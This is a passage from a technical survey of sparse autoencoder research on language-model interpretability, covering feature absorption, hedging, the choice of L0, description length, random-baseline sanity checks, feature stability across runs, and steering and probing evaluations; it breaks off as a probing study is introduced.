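The L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly, through λ, and it shrinks the values that remain nonzero. A TopK SAE drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the user chooses L0 directly and the kept values don't shrink. But a simple token gets as many features as a complicated one. BatchTopK lets the number vary by applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 and the other with 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. TopK keeps two values for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, three from the first token and one from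 the second. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and leaves every value above it unchanged.

### What came from word embeddings

*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) credits the 2015 paper by Faruqui and colleagues on overcomplete word vectors with introducing the SAE architecture, which goes a little far because the 2015 method had no encoder. SPINE, from 2017, is closer. Replacing its capped activation with a ReLU, and its two sparsity losses with L1, gives essentially the classic SAE. Other ancestors include the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s to model vision, and Makhzani and Frey's 2013 autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest values. Superposition also has a precedent in word vectors. *FaithfulSAE* cites Arora and others, who treated the vector of a word with several meanings as a superposition of vectors for its senses.

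Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extracted features from the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its first author, Adly Templeton, is almost certainly the same Adly Templeton who wrote Word Equations, the 2020 method that uses words as its dictionary.

Researchers have also made sparse vectors for sentences. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, trained a network to compress a sentence into 500 numbers and reproduce it, and scored each dimension by how similar its top ten sentences were. On image captions, the best sparse vectors scored −2.85, only slightly better than dense vectors (−3.00) and random pairs of sentences (−3.12). One of the three sparse methods, which turns the vector into a sparse list of probabilities, scored worse than random pairs. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic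 Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, decomposed token vectors into sparse features instead. Most current sentence embeddings are averages of token vectors, so averaging the tokens' sparse vectors also describes the sentence embedding, up to the reconstruction error. They also trained the dictionary of features to predict grammatical labels, and some features came to represent adjectives or numerals.

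### Why the smallest L0 can belong to the wrong features

SAEs are trained on the assumption that the sparsest accurate description uses the model's own concepts. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose a model represents two concepts, A and B, which each occur in 30% of tokens and occur together in 10%. An SAE could have one feature for each concept, or three features that are never active together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The direction for "both" is the sum of the other two, so the two dictionaries reconstruct every activation equally well.

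| Dictionary | How often each feature is active | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A only, B only, both | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.54 |

L0 is always lower for the three exclusive features, by the probability that A and B occur together. The L1 column assumes that the two concepts have perpendicular directions and that every direction in the dictionary has length 1. "Both" then needs an activation of 1.41, so L1 also falls, but by less than L0. An encoder can easily produce such features. The dot product of the activation vector with (A's direction − B's direction) is 1 when A occurs alone, 0 when both occur and −1 when B occurs alone. ReLU changes the −1 to 0, so the feature is active only when A occurs alone.

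If A and B were unrelated, they would occur together in 9% of tokens. They actually occur together in 10%, so "both" is hardly a concept of its own. The exclusive features would also pass a word intrusion test. The top examples for "A only" all contain A, so people would label the feature "A" and not notice that it does not activate on a third of A's occurrences.

### Splitting and absorption

Large SAEs often represent a concept with several features where a smaller SAE has only one, such as algebra and geometry in place of mathematics. This is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for it in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. They used spelling as a test case because the right answer is always known. In one SAE, the concept "starts with L" had split into one feature for the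 lowercase letter and another for the capital.

To count such splits, they trained a classifier on the best single feature for each letter, then on the best two, and so on. They recorded a split whenever adding a feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) Sparser SAEs had more splits. A split between capitals and lowercase letters does little harm, since both halves are easy to recognise and a user can combine them.

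Feature absorption is worse because it leaves exceptions that nobody would guess. It occurs when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE with one feature for each concept needs two active features for "short". It can save one of them as follows:

| Feature | Active when | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | the word starts with S but is not "short" | the direction for "starts with S" |
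| "Short" | the word is "short" | the directions for "short" and "starts with S" |

This is the earlier example of A and B, in the case where B never occurs without A. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss. Let p be the probability that both concepts occur, q the probability that only the general one does, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the sparsity term is p(2 − δ) + q, which falls steadily as δ grows. In their toy model, the general concept occurs in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, so full absorption lowers this term from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof puts no limit on the length of the directions. If they all have length 1, the reduction is smaller but doesn't vanish. The SAE they trained on this toy model learned the absorbed solution.

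The researchers found the same pattern in a real SAE. One Gemma Scope feature seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short", where a second feature, for the word itself, is active. The second feature's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first feature's cosine, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting the second feature to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short", but had little effect once the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

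Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. TopK SAEs have it too, so replacing the L1 penalty with a fixed number of active features does not prevent it. The true rates are probably higher than measured, because the test counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over. In toy models, absorption was often partial, with the general feature still active but much more weakly. This happened when the general concept varied in strength, and also when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

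First letters are an unusually tidy set of concepts, but Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features of any kind. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the features they sampled scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability. Of these, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages. Poorly written passages do not seem to explain this, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. Most interpretable features are thus fairly reliable, but some miss at least half of the cases that their label would lead a reader to expect. Absorption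 is one possible cause of these misses.

One proposed remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several dictionaries, each of which contains the previous one. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct activations on its own, so its general features can't leave gaps for more specific features to fill.

### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

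Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when an SAE has fewer features than the model has concepts. Suppose that "animal" occurs in 25% of inputs, "bird" occurs in a fifth of those and nowhere else, and the SAE has only one feature. Ideally, that feature would represent only "animal". The SAE would reconstruct other animals perfectly but have an error of 1 on birds, because it leaves out the "bird" direction. Since birds occur in 5% of inputs, the average error would be 0.05.

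If the feature tilts a little towards "bird", the error rises to about 0.05 on the other animals and falls to about 0.55 on birds, so the average is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.55 ≈ 0.038. The best tilt gives the "bird" direction about a quarter of the weight of the "animal" direction. This calculation assumes that the encoder and decoder use the same direction, and it ignores the b's. The ratio was also about a quarter in the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on such data.

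The reconstruction error causes this tilt, not the sparsity penalty. Raising the penalty would not help, because birds are always animals and so the tilt does not make the feature active more often. If "bird" could occur without "animal", the tilt would sometimes activate the feature unnecessarily, and a strong enough L1 penalty could remove the tilt. If the two concepts are negatively correlated, the feature includes a negative amount of the second concept, and a stronger penalty does not remove that amount.

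Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts, so the researchers measured hedging by enlarging SAEs. They trained SAEs of various sizes on Gemma 2 2B, then added 64 features to each and trained them further, alongside copies without the additions. If an old feature had absorbed part of a missing concept, its direction should move once the concept has its own feature. They measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. The result was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

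Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their inner dictionaries are very narrow. Adjusting how much each level counts in the loss gave a better balance but didn't eliminate either problem.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of concepts present, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong features. Papers on SAEs usually treat L0 as a free choice instead, plotting reconstruction error against it and preferring the design with the lower curve.

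They built a toy model with five concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so the correct L0 was 2. The first concept tended to occur with each of the other four. They initialized a BatchTopK SAE at the correct solution, limited its L0 to 1.8 and continued training. The features for the other four concepts then gained a component of the first concept. When the first concept instead tended not to occur with the others, those features gained a negative component of it.

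In a larger toy model with 50 concepts, the correct L0 was 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE mixed the concepts and had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true concepts had an error of 4.88. At that L0, the correct dictionary can describe only five of the roughly eleven concepts present at a time. Mixed features do better on average because each also captures part of the concepts that usually occur with its main one. The usual plots of error against L0 would therefore lead a researcher to reject the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too low affected every feature, whereas setting it too high mixed some features but left many correct. SAEs that started at an L0 of 2 and rose to 11 during training kept many wrong features, but those that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right ones.

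The correct L0 is unknown in a real model, so the researchers suggest measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, because features that share parts of the same concepts point in more similar directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the correct L0. For SAEs trained on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose steeply once L0 dropped below about 200. On a set of more than 100 tasks, classifiers that could use only a few features also did best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at detecting values that are far too low than at finding an exact optimum, since on one layer of Gemma it hardly changed over a wide range of L0.

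An SAE may have no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed active too often and others too rarely. The first-letter tests also suggest this, since Chanin and colleagues had found the cleanest features at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second. They warned against treating these figures as optimal because the results varied by letter.

Raising L0 can also do harm. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and tested whether features active on a sentence stay active on a paraphrase of it. They focused mainly on rare features, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

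| Active features allowed (k) | Rare features that stay active | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Near-ties may explain why some features drop out when a sentence is paraphrased. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest-ranked features. Values lie closer together further down the ranking, so a small change in wording can push a feature below the cutoff even if its value hardly changes. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Reconstruction error fell as k grew, so judging by this standard measure would have favoured the less reliable features. Huang and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps a sentence's active features ranked above their closest competitors in the paraphrase. This raised the share of rare features that stay active by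 8.83 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction error.

These findings conflict less with an optimum near 200 than they seem to. Huang and colleagues trained on 10 million tokens, compared with 500 million for the SAEs with that optimum, and set a separate cutoff for each token instead of one for the whole batch. Their "rare" group also changes with k. In an SAE with 12,288 features, the average feature can be active on at most 0.26% of tokens when k is 32 and 1.04% when k is 128. The group therefore holds unusually frequent features when k is 32 but ordinary ones when k is 128, which may account for part of the decline.

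Width had almost no effect in these tests, which went up to 12,288 features. Tian and colleagues compared SAEs with 65,000 to a million features and found that wider ones were less sensitive on average.

### Counting bits instead of active features

If neither L0 nor the reconstruction error picks out the right features, a different target might. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose description length, the number of bits needed to send the sparse vectors to someone who already has the decoder. For each active feature, the sender has to state which of the D features it is, which takes log₂ D bits, and how strong it is, which takes B bits. The description length per token is therefore at most about

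L0 (B + log₂ D).

A wider dictionary usually allows a lower L0, but every active feature then costs more to identify. The formula gives these figures for GPT-2 with B = 7:

| Description of an activation | L0 | D | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Dense activation, sent directly | 768 | not needed | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

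Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 bits for the last row. Identifying one of 50,257¹²⁸ features takes about 1,999 bits, and 13,993 is 7 × 1,999, so they seem to have multiplied by B where their formula adds it. Adding B instead still leaves the typical SAE with the shortest description, but the absurdly large dictionary in the last row comes second, well ahead of the dense activations. Its description is only 43% longer than the SAE's. The size of the dictionary itself rules it out, but the formula omits that size because the dictionary is sent only once. The comparison also somewhat favors the SAE, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

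Description length does better than L0 on the example of A and B. If one knows how often a feature is active, then sending whether it is active takes on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the probability that it is active. The table gives the cost of both dictionaries when A and B each occur in 30% of tokens.

| A and B occur together in | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
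|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of tokens | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.76 | 1.91 |
| 25% of tokens | 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.76 | 1.38 |

The exclusive features have a lower L0 in both rows. The two real concepts give a shorter description when A and B are almost unrelated, but a separate feature for "both" gives a shorter one when A and B nearly always occur together, in which case "both" is arguably a concept too.

Minimising description length does not by itself remove absorption. With "animal" in 25% of inputs and "bird" in 5%, the two real features take 1.10 bits to encode, while the absorbed pair, "bird" and "animal other than a bird", takes 1.01. An ordinary SAE that minimised description length would therefore still learn the absorbed pair. The real features take fewer bits only if the code uses the hierarchy and sends the value for "bird" only when "animal" is active, which brings the total to 0.99 bits.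 Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore suggest arranging the features in trees, and show that such a code is always shorter than the code for the absorbed pair.

Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had features that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had small fragments. Strokes are sensible features, but digits are far simpler than language. The method also requires training many SAEs and comparing only those with nearly equal errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this requirement makes the method useless for choosing L0 at a given width, since changing L0 also changes the error.

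### Blocks of directions

All these SAEs rely on the assumption that a concept is a single direction. Some concepts may need more than one dimension. The orientation of a curve, for example, returns to its start after 360 degrees, so a circle represents it naturally. An ordinary SAE has to cover the circle with many features, each for a narrow range of angles, which is another form of splitting.

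In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) group the directions of a dictionary into blocks and limit how many blocks can be active. Every direction in an active block may have a non-zero value. Specifying what is active then takes fewer bits. Choosing 64 of 32,768 individual directions takes about 664 bits, while choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks of four takes about 164, and both allow up to 64 non-zero values.

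On artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and similar shapes, the best-matching blocks accounted for 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK SAE. This was expected, because the data exactly fit the assumption behind blocks and a single direction can't trace a circle. The evidence from real networks is more informative. Fel and colleagues measured description length on DINOv3, a vision model, counting the bits needed to encode the dictionary and the remaining error. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than those of a comparable SAE at every width and sparsity they tried. Blocks with 16 dimensions available used only about three on average. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, a single block covered curves of every orientation.

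These results come from vision models, and the best block size may differ for language. Blocks also bring back the problem of arbitrary axes, though only within each block. Rotating a block's directions changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active blocks, so its individual numbers mean nothing by themselves. Fel and colleagues interpret a block by first finding the directions along which its output varies most, much as Zobnin rotated whole word embeddings to their principal axes.

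## Whether sparse features are the ones the model uses

Absorption, hedging and a badly chosen L0 can all give an SAE features that differ from the model's own concepts. With no list of those concepts to check against, researchers have relied on indirect evidence for four different claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The sparse code reconstructs the activation. | The error is small, and the model predicts text almost as well when the reconstruction replaces the activation. |
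| The features make sense to people. | Someone who has read a feature's label can predict which new passages activate it. |
| The features recur. | A second training run, started from different random numbers, finds the same ones. |
| Changing a feature changes the output as predicted. | Someone predicts the effect in advance, and the output changes in that way and in no other. |

Only the last of the four claims is about what the model does with a feature, so it is the closest to a claim that feature-based explanations are faithful. A good label only makes a feature plausible. A high score is evidence for any of the four claims only if a method that has learned little about the model would score lower.

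### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used data built from known features to test whether good reconstruction means an SAE has learned the right features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. They looked for the true directions among the learned ones and measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the data that the reconstruction captures.

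When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true directions. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. In a more realistic version, the most common features could occur about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered only 7% to 9%.

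Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered in the realistic version were common, and they missed the long tail of rare features. The low percentages therefore understate how much of the data these SAEs describe. With the frequencies used in this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%.

That explanation doesn't apply when all features are equally common, but that version of the test is unusually crowded, with 20 of 3,200 features present at once in only 100 dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so the 20 present features add random interference of about 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45 to the activation's dot product with any other direction. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then have a dot product above 1, which is a typical value for a present feature. Even an encoder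 that used the true directions would pick many wrong features. For Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions and 160 active features out of 73,728, the same estimate gives only about five such absent features. Still, TopK found the directions in the crowded test, so crowding alone doesn't explain why the other types failed.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran eight SAEs on a synthetic benchmark whose features are correlated and hierarchical. A BatchTopK SAE explained 89% of the variance, but the average cosine between a true direction and its best match was only 0.49. However, ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by feature recovery, except for one swapped pair. Reconstructing better than another SAE can therefore be a sign of better features, even though good reconstruction guarantees little. This isn't a general rule, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found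 that mixed features reconstruct better than correct ones when L0 is too low.

In a real model, one can replace an activation with its reconstruction and check whether the model still predicts text well. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn this check into a guarantee about new text. Leaving out the margins for sampling error, their bound is

R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη,

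where R(M) is the original model's expected loss and R(h) is the loss of a copy that runs on reconstructions made from a fixed pool of features. The term ε is the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes, η is how often a new text needs a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that a single text can produce. They count a bound as informative if it is better than the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. For GPT-2, with 50,257 tokens, that loss is about 15.6 bits per token, which is a lenient standard. GPT-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B all met it. In Llama, later layers were easier to certify, partly because reconstruction errors there grew less on their way to the output. The guarantee covers the reconstruction as a whole, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly exclude the meaning and causal role of single features.

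Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error can also preserve different information. Suppose that two SAEs have the same L0, but SAE A gets the first of two coordinates wrong by 0.5 and SAE B gets the second wrong by the same amount. Their errors are equal, but only A's error harms a classifier that uses just the first coordinate. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that this can happen and adds a training term that preserves the predictions of linear classifiers. On GPT-2, the term reduced the distortion of those predictions by about 11% without increasing the reconstruction error. But the resulting SAEs were worse at preserving GPT-2's ability to work out who receives something in a sentence with two names. On another model, the term did not improve classifiers that use only a few features.

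### High scores with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built controls by freezing or constraining part of an SAE during training. They trained all versions on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with 500 million tokens. In the frozen decoder, the features' directions keep their random starting values. In the soft-frozen decoder, they can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with those values. In the frozen encoder, random numbers determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

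The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Probing uses the most predictive features to classify texts, for example by language or topic, and guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The interpretability test uses a language model to label each feature and then predict from the label which passages activate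 it. On this test, trained SAEs scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87, while guessing would score 0.5.

The paper's headline figures compare the trained SAE with whichever control scored best on each test. The control scored 0.87 to the trained SAE's 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 to 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 to 0.72 on editing. No single control matches the trained SAE on all three tests. The soft-frozen decoder does well on interpretability and editing but scores 0.06 lower than the trained SAE on probing, while the frozen decoder nearly matches it on probing but falls far behind on editing. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

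The baseline for the editing scores is about 0.5, not zero, because an edit that changes nothing never alters the intended fact but always leaves the others alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect, while the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is a real success. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, which is little evidence for or against any of them.

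The controls are also only partly random. Interpretability and probing depend only on when features are active, which the encoder determines, and both versions with a restricted decoder let the encoder learn freely. When the encoder itself was random, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The soft-frozen decoder can learn useful directions as well. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to some concept, whereas unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a concept's direction has essentially no chance of lying within the permitted range, but this rules out only a near-exact match. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, the cosine to a concept can reach only about 0.31, and the editing score dropped to 0.68, still well above 0.5.

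So an SAE can score well on these tests without freely learned directions, but its features may still be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The soft-frozen SAEs also preserved the model's predictions about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, so a certificate of the kind that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose would probably not distinguish the two.

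### Features of untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, a family of research models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained embeddings, and another used the model as it was before training. They then trained SAEs on every version and had a language model label 100 features from each.

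For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the score fell nearly to chance. This suggests that the high scores depend on each word having a consistent vector. A random network passes on much of the information in these vectors, so an SAE can find features for particular words, and such features are easy to label.

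Heap and colleagues found that the features themselves differed between the trained and randomised models in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, features in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. If an explanation should change when someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, the average score fails that test, but many individual features may pass it.

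Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. They add that an SAE on a random network may correctly describe the little that such a network does. They also note that earlier work on chess models found far more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork is not tied to a single input token, so an SAE has less to find in a network that only passes tokens along.

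### Features that change between runs

If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second training run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing each feature of one SAE with exactly one feature of the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

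They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting values. The two runs shared 42% of their features. For a much larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of each SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Across all nine runs, roughly 100,000 features each appeared in only one run, about three times the number in a single SAE.

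Shared features had better labels on average, but many of these unshared features had good labels too. One, with a label score of 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.10.

A partial defence is that a model may have far more concepts than an SAE has room for, so each run finds a different, equally real selection. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because larger SAEs should then overlap more, and Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. Larger SAEs also split concepts more finely, and there may be many equally good ways to split them.

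SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller L1-trained SAEs had found that over 90% of features recurred. Longer training also increased the overlap. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that one SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, after 5% of training, while most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting values. Both papers identify rare features as the main weakness. SAEs failed to recover them in the artificial data, and in Pythia the least active features were the least likely to recur, though with many exceptions.

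### Features that change with the size of the SAE

Even if all training runs at one SAE size produced the same features, an SAE of another size might divide the same activations differently. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether an SAE of any size finds canonical units, meaning features that are unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts.

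To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and adding the feature counts it twice. They found many examples of both in GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features. The smaller SAEs were therefore missing some features entirely, and more training data would not necessarily fix this. Other features of the larger SAEs replaced existing ones, and swapping them in usually lowered both L0 and the error.

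Some of these replacements resembled several features of the smaller SAE, as a feature for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". The sparsity penalty favors such combinations because one active feature replaces two, as with the feature for "both" in the example of A and B.

Leask and colleagues looked for the parts of such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It decomposed a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and many parts resembled features of smaller SAEs. This shows that the direction for Einstein has a readable decomposition, but not that the model computes with the parts. A model could use the direction for Einstein as one unit, and that direction could still lie near those for scientists and Germany because the texts about them overlap. Someone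 also has to choose the size of the meta-SAE, so its parts may not be the smallest ones either. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

### Predicting what a change will do

Features that depend on the training run or the size of the SAE can still have predictable effects. Researchers usually find a feature by correlation and then use it by changing its value, but a feature that correlates with an output does not necessarily affect it. Suppose two coordinates of an activation always have the same value, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does nothing. No amount of ordinary text would reveal this, because the coordinates never differ in it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen,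 2026) proves a general version of this point and measures how much it matters in practice.

Their alternative to correlation is the model's gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to every number in the activation. For a change Δ to an activation H, the predicted effect on the output F is the average of

Δ · ∇F(H)

over the texts. They compared this prediction with one from a regression of the output on the feature's activation, using four models and tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When they set single features to zero, the gradient gave the correct sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, while the regression did so in 17% to 35%.

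The regression did worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It used only the last token of each text, where many features that affected the answer were never active. The gradient was also more accurate outside these cases. For small changes along a feature's direction, it was almost exact, while the regression typically overstated the effect by a factor of more than 100. But when the researchers raised a feature to five times its highest observed activation, the effect usually differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half.

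In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first for this task barely changed the probability, while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403.

Researchers can predict the effects of changing particular features, and features chosen by gradient usually have larger effects than those chosen by correlation. But these predictions come from the model's gradient, not from the features' labels, and the gradient would predict the effect of a small change along a random direction just as well. If a label is part of a faithful explanation, someone who has read it should also be able to predict what changing the feature does.

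### Steering by a feature's label

Steering tests whether the model uses a feature by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. If the feature is labeled "cake", the text should shift to the topic of cake. AxBench (Wu et al., 2025), a steering benchmark, has a language model give the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so fluent text about cake that ignores the instruction scores zero.

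According to the summary in Chanin (2026), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, SAE features did worse on AxBench than asking the model to write about the concept. They also did worse than a direction obtained by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. Unlike an SAE, that method needs labelled examples of the concept. An SAE could therefore still help researchers find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, even if another method is better at steering towards them.

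Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether SAEs with more readable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity, and compared every pair. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was highest (0.54) for the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50, and disappeared at an L0 of 520 or more.

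Many features barely affect the output even when strongly amplified. Wang and colleagues therefore selected features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, so some features do steer well. With the selected features, the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance was about zero. A high average interpretability score is therefore a poor guide to which SAE to use for steering. Because the study compares averages for whole SAEs, it doesn't show that a readable feature steers worse than an unreadable one.

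### Classifying text with a few features

Probing is another way to test whether SAE features are useful. If the features matched the model's concepts, a classifier trained on a few of them should need fewer examples and be more robust to misleading data than one trained on the whole activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and its public SAEs. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied directly to the activations.

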